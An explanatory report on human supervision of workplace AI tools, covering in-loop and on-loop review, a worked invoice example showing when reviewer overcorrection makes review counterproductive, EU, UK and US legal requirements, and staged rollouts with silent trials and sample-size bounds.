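# Human supervision of AI tools at work: trial periods, correction of errors, and who answers for the results

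## What it means to put an AI tool to work under supervision

Human supervision of an AI tool means that a person checks what the tool produces, corrects its mistakes and usually answers for the result. The tools are programs that have learned from large amounts of data to write text, sort documents, answer questions or carry out tasks on a computer. Their output is often right, but they sometimes produce errors, which tend to look as finished as correct work. Employers who introduce these tools therefore usually promise that an employee will check the work.

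In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day, according to Gallup's running survey of workplace use, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among employees who use AI, 51% write or edit with it, 49% search or do research, 16% code and 16% automate a process, according to Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026). Only 26% of employees told Gallup that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI. Someone who drafts a customer letter with a chatbot is supervising an AI tool, whether or not a manager has described the job that way.

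Among US physicians surveyed by the American Medical Association (AMA), 81% use AI in their practice, up from 38% in 2023, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026). The AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (2026) reports that 39% of physicians use it to summarize medical research and standards of care, the most common use, and 30% use it to draft discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes.

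In software teams, the tool is often an agent, a program that takes a series of steps by itself, such as editing files and running tests. People still supervise many agents closely. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. In that study, 68% of the systems ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

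### The places a person can take

The usual phrase for all this is "human in the loop", which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to three fields. In aviation, the human in the loop was an operator who had to prevent harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, it was someone who had to authorise a grave action, and in machine learning it was someone whose labels and feedback trained the system. An employee who supervises an AI tool may have to do all three jobs at once, and being good at one does not mean being good at the others.

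*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) sorts the arrangements more cleanly, by what happens if the person does nothing. If nothing takes effect without that person's approval, there is a human in the loop. A permission prompt works this way: an AI agent stops and asks its user to approve one action, such as deleting a file, before carrying it out. If the output goes ahead by default and the person can only stop or change it, there is a human on the loop. The two can look almost the same on a screen. Accounting software that posts an invoice when a clerk clicks "approve" has a human in the loop. Software that posts it after 24 hours unless the clerk objects has a human on the loop, and it will post the invoice even if the clerk is off sick that day.

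A person can also review samples of an AI tool's work and its results afterwards. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI learning assistant chatted with 159 students, and the tutors' job was to read anonymised logs of the conversations and give feedback on at least five a week. The course team used that feedback to update the assistant only once in that time, too late to help a student who had received a bad explanation weeks earlier.

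Baum and Laux class this as a delayed form of being on the loop. Their test is whether the person can act before the output takes effect, however many hours pass. A clerk who reads a week's invoices on Friday, before the payment run, can still save the company money on each of them. By Monday, the clerk can only recover a payment or improve next week's coding, which often costs more.

Large organisations combine these positions. In a radiology example from *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a radiologist overrides individual outputs, clinical safety officers look for patterns across many cases, a committee can limit the tool to certain groups of patients, and the clinical lead can suspend it. None of these positions guarantees that anyone is paying attention. According to Baum and Laux, a person who must approve every decision but clicks "approve" without judging it is in the loop but provides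 no oversight.

### Who does what, and how reviewing fails

Supervised use of an AI tool always involves three parties. The provider is the company that develops the tool or puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the tool in its own work. Both terms come from the European Union's AI Act, which gives providers and deployers different legal duties. The reviewer is the employee, usually of the deployer, who checks, approves or corrects the output. The provider can change the tool, the deployer decides which work to give it and how many items a reviewer must get through in an hour, and the reviewer can usually change only the item under review.

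RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes two ways reviewing can fail, using terms long familiar from work on automation. A commission error is acting on a tool's wrong recommendation, as when the tool assigns a laptop to "office supplies" and the clerk approves it. An omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when software meant to mark duplicate invoices misses one and the clerk pays the supplier twice. Unlike the first clerk, the second had no wrong answer on the screen to question, so only a habit of independent checking would have helped. Researchers have studied the tendencies behind both errors as automation bias, which is following a recommendation instead of checking for oneself, and complacency, which is monitoring less because the system has usually been right.

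A reviewer who is looking for mistakes will sometimes see one that isn't there and change a correct output. Discussions of supervision often leave out this problem, known as overcorrection. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, however, Lonkar (2026) asks organisations that process financial documents to count four things separately: the machine errors a reviewer corrects, the machine errors a reviewer accepts, the correct outputs a reviewer needlessly changes, and the ambiguous cases a reviewer passes on to someone else. He argues that the mere presence of a checkpoint is not evidence of safety.

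### A worked example: 10,000 invoices a month

Suppose a company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month and buys an AI tool to code them, which means assigning each one to the right account in the books, such as rent, travel or repairs. The tool gets 2% of the codes wrong, or 200 a month, and a reviewer in the accounts department checks every invoice before the system posts it.

Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the "Boring" Stuff*, describes a study by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT, who surveyed 277 accountants and examined task records from 79 small and mid-sized firms. The AI tools classify transactions, and accountants review the results. Firms using the tools finished their monthly statements 7.5 days sooner. Senior accountants tended to step in when the tool's confidence dropped, while junior staff more often accepted its answer even when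 it was marked as uncertain, so the quality of the review depends partly on who does it.

Four quantities are enough to describe the invoice case. N is the number of items and e is the tool's error rate. The catch rate, c, is the share of the tool's errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. The overcorrection rate, o, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The tool makes Ne errors, and the reviewer misses a share 1 − c of them. The tool also gets N(1 − e) items right, and the reviewer spoils a share o of those. Adding the two groups gives

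errors left after review = N[e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o]

Suppose the reviewer corrects 60% of the 200 errors but also changes 1% of the 9,800 correct codes to wrong ones. That leaves 80 of the original errors and adds 98 new ones, so the month ends with 178. Checking all 10,000 invoices has therefore removed a net 22 errors. If the reviewer instead makes 1.5% of the correct codes wrong, that adds 147 errors and brings the total to 227, more than the 200 there would have been without the review.

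The break-even point follows directly. Without review there are Ne errors, so review reduces the count only if e(1 − c) + (1 − e)o is less than e. Subtracting e(1 − c) from both sides leaves (1 − e)o < ec. Review therefore breaks even when

ec = (1 − e)o

The left side is the errors that the reviewer removes, and the right side is the errors that the reviewer adds, each as a share of all items. With a 2% error rate and a 60% catch rate, the two sides are equal at an overcorrection rate of about 1.22%. This threshold is low because right answers outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a reviewer who seems careful can exceed it.

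| Tool's error rate | Catch rate | Overcorrection rate | Errors without review | Missed | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 0% | 200 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 2% | 60% | 1% | 200 | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| 2% | 60% | 1.5% | 200 | 80 | 147 | 227 |
| 1% | 60% | 1% | 100 | 40 | 99 | 139 |

The bottom row is perhaps the least expected. The reviewer is exactly as good as in the second row, but the provider has halved the tool's error rate, and review now makes matters worse. A check that was worth having when the company bought the tool can therefore become harmful because the tool improved. The break-even error rate is e = o/(c + o), which is about 1.6% for this reviewer.

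Measured values for c and o are harder to find. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, provides one pair. The researchers planted errors among the system's ratings and asked experts whether they agreed with each rating. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, review breaks even when the tool is wrong about 18.5% of the time. Roughly a quarter of the judgments in the study concerned planted errors, so the experts' objections would have helped there if each had led to a correction. Among the 10,000 invoices, the same rates would leave 1,092 errors instead of 200. The invoice figure is more a warning than a forecast, because judging a lesson leaves more room for opinion than coding an invoice, and experts who objected to a rating often did not revise their own.

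The company would have trouble seeing any of this from its own records. In the 178-error month, the reviewer makes 218 changes, 120 good and 98 bad, but the log counts them all as corrections. If overcorrection rises to 1.5%, the log shows 267 corrections, and the reviewer appears to be working harder. To find the true rates, someone has to independently check a sample of finished invoices, including those the reviewer left alone. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on measuring the time AI saves, Lijo (2026) says the auditor should not know whether AI was used in the work.

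The formula gives every error the same weight, but some errors do more harm than others. Lonkar contrasts a wrong letter in a paragraph of text with an amount that changes from 1,250.00 to 12,500.00. A reviewer who reliably catches the second kind may be worth employing even if the total number of errors goes up. The time spent on review also matters. Under Lonkar's rule, review is worthwhile when the average loss it prevents is greater than its cost. If checking takes one minute per invoice, the reviewer in the second row spends 10,000 minutes to remove 22 errors, so a wrong code would have to take more than about seven and a half hours to correct for the review to save time. With no overcorrection, the figure would be 83 minutes.

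Lijo arrives at a similar threshold using a model without overcorrection. If an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair and 600 to undo if it goes uncaught, checking takes more time than it saves when the tool is wrong less than about 0.85% of the time. The exact number matters less than how it depends on the stakes, because the same tool with the same error rate can be worth checking in one office but not in another.

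### Four views and four questions

People who accept all of this arithmetic still disagree about what an organisation should do. Four views dominate the argument:

- A person should approve each important output before it takes effect.
- Supervision should be a stage that the tool passes through, with close checking at first and less as the tool proves itself.
- Automated checks should replace routine approval, so that people spend their attention on the cases that need judgment.
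- Sign-off by an employee does little to stop errors and mostly moves blame downwards, from the provider and the deployer to the reviewer.

Many practitioners see close supervision as a stage. Almost all of those interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as the present default, and many expected to move to a human on the loop as confidence grew. RAND similarly advises managers to introduce an AI tool as they would a new hire, starting with less critical tasks.

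Which view is right depends on questions that can be investigated. Do people catch the errors of a tool they supervise, or do they miss too many, and overcorrect too often, for their approval to do much good? Can an employer design the work so that the same people do better? Do employees' corrections make the tool more accurate, as the idea of a supervised period often assumes? When a wrong output gets through and causes a loss, who is legally liable: the provider, the deployer, or the reviewer who approved it?

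## The case for having a person approve each important output

People who want an employee to approve each important output usually argue first that the employee may have information the tool lacks access to. Suppose the invoice tool codes a bill for van hire as travel, which is usually correct. The clerk remembers that the company moved offices that month, which nothing on the invoice indicates, and changes the code to relocation.

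In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data, describes an automated system that reviews documents for welfare claims. Some claimants have income records that conflict with what they declared, or hardship that no document shows. Fixed criteria handle such cases badly, so the EDPS wants the system to alert a person and, where necessary, hand over the decision. It also considers the moment before an output takes effect the most valuable time to step in, because a later audit cannot undo a claimant's three months without money.

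An approver also gives the people affected someone to argue with. If a tool marks down an applicant for a two-year gap in employment, she can explain to a recruiter that she was caring for a parent, and a recruiter with the power to overrule the tool can put her back on the list.

It is unfair to hold people answerable for results they could neither foresee nor prevent. An organisation that wants somebody to answer for a tool's output therefore needs a person who understood the tool and had a real chance to intervene. The simplest way to arrange this is to hold the output until that person approves it.

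The case for approval applies only to important outputs. Importance depends mostly on how much an output affects somebody's life and how hard it would be to undo. A box of pens recorded under the wrong expense code, for example, can wait for the year-end check.

### Meaningful human control

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) sets out the argument from responsibility in detail. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from the debate on autonomous weapons, where a campaign group used it for the principle that people, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars liked the principle, but nobody had defined it precisely enough to guide engineers designing systems or legislators drafting laws.

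Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being in the loop is not enough to give a person control. Someone whose job is to press a button when a light comes on takes part in the process but controls very little of it. Even a person whose deliberate act causes the outcome may lack control if they cannot understand what the system is able to do.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked when people are responsible for ordinary actions. Fischer and Ravizza answered that the process leading to the action must respond to reasons and must be the person's own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see strong reasons to go out and help an injured neighbour but still stay indoors, because the process behind the behaviour does not respond to those reasons. Someone who settles a serious matter by tossing a coin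 has adopted the coin as a way of deciding, and cannot blame it afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and turn the two requirements into conditions they call tracking and tracing.

**Tracking** means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on them. A good record is not sufficient. Borrowing from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask what the system would have done if things had been different. For a relevant fact P, a system that tracks P meets two tests:

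- if P were true, the system would register P;
- if P were false, the system would not register P.

One example is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It seemed to work perfectly, but most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was detecting the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

An invoice tool can fail in the same way. If it codes everything from one travel agency as travel, it makes no mistakes until the agency bills for a training course. A clerk who reads the invoice corrects the fault, because the tool and the clerk together respond to what the company bought. If the clerk checks only the supplier's name before approving, they miss the same errors as the tool. Tracking doesn't have to be perfect, and how reliable it must be depends on the use. A care robot, for instance, should respond more readily to signs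 of distress than a robot in a shop.

**Tracing** requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects its use may have. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from cases such as the drunk driver, who may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible because of an earlier choice to drink. Responsibility for a system's error can likewise be traced back to someone who chose the system, configured it or failed to check it.

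Even when everyone acts in good faith, there may be nobody who both knows a system's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. The programmers may know the limits but assume that the users will answer for its use, while the users accept that responsibility but overestimate what the system can do. In an accounts department, this happens if the provider's engineers know that the tool misreads credit notes but the clerk who signs them off does not.

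Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that operators have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check feasible. If an operator could not have known about a fault, responsibility may shift to the designers.

This supports the approval view only in part. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that a person can be in control from a distance and well before the event, whereas some critics of autonomous weapons hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. A finance manager who tests the invoice tool, restricts it to suppliers on which it is reliable and accepts responsibility for the results could satisfy the tracing condition without approving any invoices, while a clerk who approves all 10,000 without understanding the tool does not satisfy it. Approving each item is justified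 where cases differ in ways that nobody could list in advance, which is more true of welfare claims than of stationery invoices. Even then, control does not guarantee good conduct, because a person can be fully in control of a system and use it for a bad purpose.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

European law required human involvement in some important decisions before the present generation of AI tools existed. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly serious way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or made with the person's consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person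 obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". It applies if software alone refuses a loan, but it is less clear whether it applies when an employee looks at the software's score and clicks "refuse".

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, an applicant could be left with no one to explain the decision, because the lender that made it could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which knew how the score was calculated, could say that it had decided nothing.

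Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, read the ruling as a test of whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one. On that reading, the decision can count as automated even if the employee responsible had full power to decide otherwise. The EDPS reaches a similar position from a practical example. In 2017, police in Durham, in northern England, began using a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed the rating. The EDPS advises deployers to treat a system as if it were operating on its own when operators rely on its recommendations this much.

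Article 22 will rarely matter for supplier invoices, but it matters for decisions about people. Suppose the company in the worked example buys a second tool, which scores 10,000 job applications a month, and one recruiter must approve every result. In a month of 160 working hours, the recruiter has about 58 seconds per application, even if they do nothing else. If the recruiter nearly always follows the score, a court could well conclude that the score was the decision.

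### What the AI Act expects of the overseer

The EU's AI Act gives more detail on what the human should be able to do, but its oversight rules cover only high-risk systems, meaning certain AI in regulated products and a closed list of uses in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and policing. It includes filtering job applications but not coding supplier invoices. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the European Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market to qualify as high-risk.

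For high-risk systems, the text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to deliver the system in such a way that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its capacities and limits, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
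- stop it safely, with a button or a similar procedure.

Article 14 requires that people be able to do these things, in proportion to the risk, but it does not generally require anyone to approve each output, so a human on the loop may be enough. It requires individual approval only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive that rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The Act therefore accepts the reasons for individual approval much more fully than it requires the approval itself.

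The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an employer that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Formal authority may not be enough. The EDPS points out that operators may hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right.

Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system and keep any automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives that the workers will be subject to it. Deployers must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about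 them.

These duties to inform support the argument about contesting decisions, because people cannot challenge a tool's part in a decision unless they know it had one. Article 86 of the Act also gives people seriously affected by such a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator, describes the right as covering every area of Annex III except critical infrastructure.

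### The new dates, and the draft guidelines

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 are not yet binding. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment's preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

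How the rules treat existing systems may matter more to an employer than the delay. A high-risk system on the market or in service before the new date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. A private company that installs a recruitment tool in 2026 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore use it for years without owing its applicants or recruiters anything under Article 26, though the GDPR still applies.

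The amendment also softened a duty that covers AI tools in general. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but must now take measures to support its development.

Adding a human reviewer will not take a tool out of the EU AI Act's high-risk category. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May 2026, classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, and human involvement does not change that purpose. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight cannot also be a reason to exclude them from the category. For employers, Angene (2026) concludes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a person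 makes the final choice.

Human involvement can still matter indirectly. A provider may exempt an Annex III system that, for example, performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work, or improves something a person has already finished. How people use the system can help show that its task is that limited. Systems that profile people are never exempt, and a tool that scores job applicants almost certainly profiles them. A provider also cannot gain the exemption by splitting one high-risk system into several parts that look harmless. The European Commission would assess the parts as a whole, and would do the same for a group of AI agents working together.

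Laux and Ruschemeier see a weakness in these exemptions. A tool meant only to support a person's judgment may end up steering it, because of the bias named in Article 14. Yet the provider itself assesses whether the system is exempt, and if it concludes that it is, Article 14 does not apply.

The May text is a draft for consultation. Even the final guidelines will not be law, but regulators will use them as a starting point. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and the Commission promised to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

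### Britain, California and Colorado

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 addresses nominal approval. It replaced Britain's version of Article 22 with a test that treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. The Act also loosened the older restriction, so organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people concerned, let them make representations, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Tighter limits remain where the decision relies on sensitive data, such as health records. For most decisions, British law therefore puts more weight on human review afterwards than on human approval beforehand.

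The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in significant decisions, including hiring, promotion and dismissal. Human involvement takes a tool outside those rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The recruiter with 58 seconds per application would find it hard to show that they had done this analysis. Businesses already using such tools have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

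Separate California civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated tools. They cover even tools that only help a person decide, so they apply whether or not a person reviews the output.

Colorado's position is less settled. Its 2024 AI law covered systems that were a substantial factor in employment decisions, and let people appeal adverse decisions, with human review where technically feasible. In 2025 legislators postponed the law's start from February 2026 to the end of June 2026, and debate over its content continued. Employers in Colorado should check the current text before relying on the 2024 version.

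### A provider's duty and a deployer's workplace

Laux and Ruschemeier support effective oversight, but they find a central mismatch in how the AI Act assigns responsibility for automation bias. The Act is, as far as they know, the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and it places the explicit duty concerning that bias on the provider, which controls the tool's design, interface and instructions. Psychological research also links automation bias to tiredness, workload, task complexity, training, and whether people must account for their decisions, and the deployer controls most of these factors. For example, the provider of the recruitment tool can put a warning on every screen, but it can't give the recruiter more than 58 seconds.

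Providers may also respond in ways that do little good. Laux and Ruschemeier expect some to treat the duty as a matter of notification and add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. Others may have an incentive to make the tool present its output as uncertain, so that reviewers err towards rejecting it. The overcorrection then harms the deployer and anyone who loses a job interview because of it. Enough overcorrection can make review worse than no review, as in the invoice example.

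Article 14 does not mention the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people trust an algorithm less than a human even after seeing that it is more accurate. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this may reflect a choice to tolerate human mistakes as long as power does not shift to the machine. Someone who puts human autonomy first could defend that choice, but not on the grounds that review reduces errors.

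Laux and Ruschemeier themselves give the best reply to the mismatch. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training and support. Read together with Article 14, that plausibly includes making overseers aware of automation bias, to the extent that the deployer controls its causes. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a paragraph in a manual would not achieve that if nobody changed how they worked.

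Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a provider can specify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out, and Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use. A provider could state how many applications one person can properly review in an hour, but it has little commercial reason to do so because a low limit makes the tool more expensive to run. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out such measures.

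Laux and Ruschemeier would fill the gap through the technical standards meant to add detail to the Act. They want those standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, to cover other biases, and ideally to bind deployers too. Such standards could change with the evidence, without an amendment to the Act.

Proving a breach would still be hard, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad approval does not show that bias caused it. Sometimes people also disagree about the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the promised 80%. The deployer may still judge the selection fair, and such a ratio is not decisive under EU discrimination law.

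For now, they expect courts to depend on experts who examine the conditions of the work, including the time stamps on decisions. If the time stamps show a recruiter approving 400 rejections in an hour, at nine seconds each, an expert can say a lot about the quality of the review without knowing what the recruiter was thinking.

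## The case for a supervised period that ends when the tool has proved itself

When a company first installs an invoice tool, nobody knows how often it will be wrong about that company's invoices. People who favour a supervised period accept that an employee should check everything at first, but they expect less checking to be needed as evidence builds up. Northeastern University's *Learning from Accountants* (2026) describes this path for invoice coding, where the share of invoices needing significant human work should fall over time.

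Overcorrection also supports their case, because once the tool has improved enough, a company that never relaxes its checks may be paying for checks that add mistakes.

Even when a tool improves, someone still has to decide how closely to supervise it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the tasks with the agent and can take over at any moment. A consultant leaves the planning and the work to the agent but gives it direction. An approver is roughly a human in the loop, and an observer is roughly a human on the loop. Developers can make a highly capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task.

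### Six stages for the invoice tool

A cautious company could introduce the tool in this order:

1. Measure the existing work. An experienced accountant recodes a random sample of past invoices, to find out how often the clerks are wrong and how long they take.
2. Run a silent trial. The tool codes live invoices, but the clerks can't see its answers and carry on as before.
3. Show suggestions. The tool's code appears beside the invoice, and the clerk still enters the code.
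4. Approve every output. The tool enters the code, and the system posts nothing until the clerk approves it.
5. Check samples. The tool posts invoices by itself, and a reviewer checks a random selection before the payment run.
6. Review exceptions only. The reviewer sees invoices that the tool marks as uncertain or that meet a fixed rule, such as a very large amount, plus a small random sample of the rest.

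Measuring the accuracy of existing work matters because clerks may make more mistakes than their company assumes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics turns employers' written accounts of workplace injuries into standard codes, such as "janitor" for the job or "fracture" for the injury. Until the 2014 survey, people did all of this coding by hand. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes how the Bureau tested a machine-learning model on the same task. A panel of experts recoded 1,000 cases to establish the right answers, and the Bureau kept those cases out of the model's training data. The model matched the experts' occupation codes in 74.3% of cases, compared with 68.3% for human coding. For the event that caused the injury, such as a fall, the model matched in 61.7% of cases and human coding in 52.2%. If the Bureau had judged the model by its agreement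 with the existing codes, it would have marked many right answers as mistakes.

A company that goes straight from a silent trial to approvals never learns whether suggestions help the people who see them. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Note to Reviewer* sets out a study of whether suggested codes would make the Bureau's own coders more accurate, ease their work or cut costs.

### Silent trials

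Medicine has the most experience with silent trials. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) identifies the lack of local evidence on a tool's performance, equity and safety as a major gap in how hospitals adopt AI. A tool that works in one hospital may fail in the next, and a silent trial can reveal the failure before it affects any patient.

A good test result can be badly misleading. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built in Toronto to predict from ultrasound images which infants with a swollen kidney would eventually need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, the model scored 0.90 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients without telling the clinicians what it predicted, and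 its score fell to 0.50. At the chosen cut-off, it classed every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that were not.

The new patients were younger on average, and a different share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely improved the model's score. The main problem was the file format. The researchers had trained the model on JPEGs, and the new images were PNGs. When they saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to about 0.85. They then retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial, in which it scored 0.91. An invoice tool could fail in much the same way if a large supplier switched from digital invoices to scanned ones.

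A silent trial can also include deliberately difficult cases. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends using this stage, before the system's output reaches a clinician, to check for bias across patient groups and to test the system on images that are distorted by metal implants or show anatomy unlike anything in its training data.

Many published trials are much less thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, covers 75 of the 891 articles found by searching three databases for work published from 2015 to 2025. Most of the 75 reported technical scores like the one from Toronto. Far fewer reported checking the tool's output against what was true of the clinic's patients, and the thoroughness of those checks varied widely. The people running the trials also paid relatively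 little attention to the staff and how they would use the tool.

Health care has no formal guidelines for running silent trials. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says some trials used measures with no clinical use. Her co-author Melissa McCradden would like silent trials to become mandatory.

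Some of the missing work is easy to add. Kwong and colleagues timed their software, which took less than a minute per prediction, and surveyed families about the use of AI in their care. But a silent trial cannot measure how often a reviewer catches the tool's errors, because the reviewer never sees the output. A hospital or an accounts department has to measure that later, once people are using the tool.

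### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose an accountant checks 300 randomly chosen invoices and finds no errors. The tool's true error rate, p, is probably not zero, since a tool that is wrong once in 1,000 invoices would usually pass this test. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The conventional 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

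(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, to one decimal place. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Three hundred checked cases with no errors support the claim that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support the claim that it is below 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction in the claimed rate requires checking ten times as many cases.

The rule assumes that the checker finds every error. If a reviewer catches only a share c of them, some cases that look clean may contain errors, and the bound becomes 3/(n × c). With a catch rate of 60%, 300 apparently clean invoices give a bound of 3/(300 × 0.6), or about 1.7%. The reviewer in the invoice example does more harm than good once the error rate falls below 1.6%, so the company could not yet conclude that full approval had become counterproductive. It would need 500 apparently clean invoices to claim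 an error rate below 1%.

Most samples will contain some errors, and the bound then rises quickly. These figures assume perfect checking:

| Errors found | 95% upper bound | Bound with 300 cases | Cases needed to support "below 1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% | about 475 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1% | 630 |
| 6 | 11.8/n | 3.9% | about 1,200 |

At a 2% error rate, the invoice tool would make six errors on average in 300 cases. If it made six, the company's best estimate of the rate would be right, but the company could not rule out a rate nearly twice as high.

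The company also has to set the sample size in advance, because almost any tool will eventually produce a long run of clean invoices. Suppose a manager instead stops checking after 300 clean invoices in a row. A tool that gets 2% of invoices wrong will produce such a run after about 21,400 invoices on average, or just over two months' work. If the reviewer notices only 60% of the errors, an apparently clean run will take only about 3,000 invoices, and the manager will stop checking within a fortnight.

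Errors also tend to cluster. If the 300 invoices come from 12 suppliers, they are good evidence about those 12 but weak evidence about other suppliers, so each important type of invoice needs its own sample.

### Moving up, and moving back down

The company should write down its criteria before the trial starts, before anyone has a result to defend. To move from approval to sampling, it might require the upper bound on the tool's error rate to be lower than the clerks' measured error rate, both overall and for large payments. The people checking the sample should not see the tool's answer first, or they may simply agree with it. The last stage also depends on the tool flagging answers that are likely to be wrong, so the company should check that answers marked as 95% certain are right about 95% of the time.

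The company also needs a rule for returning to closer supervision. Suppose that once the tool starts posting invoices by itself, the reviewer checks a random 300 each month, and the company returns to full approval if five or more are wrong. If the tool's real error rate is 0.5%, this will happen by chance in about one month in 50. If the rate has jumped to 3%, the company will return to full approval in the first month about 95% of the time. At a minute per invoice, checking the sample takes five hours, compared with 167 hours for all 10,000.

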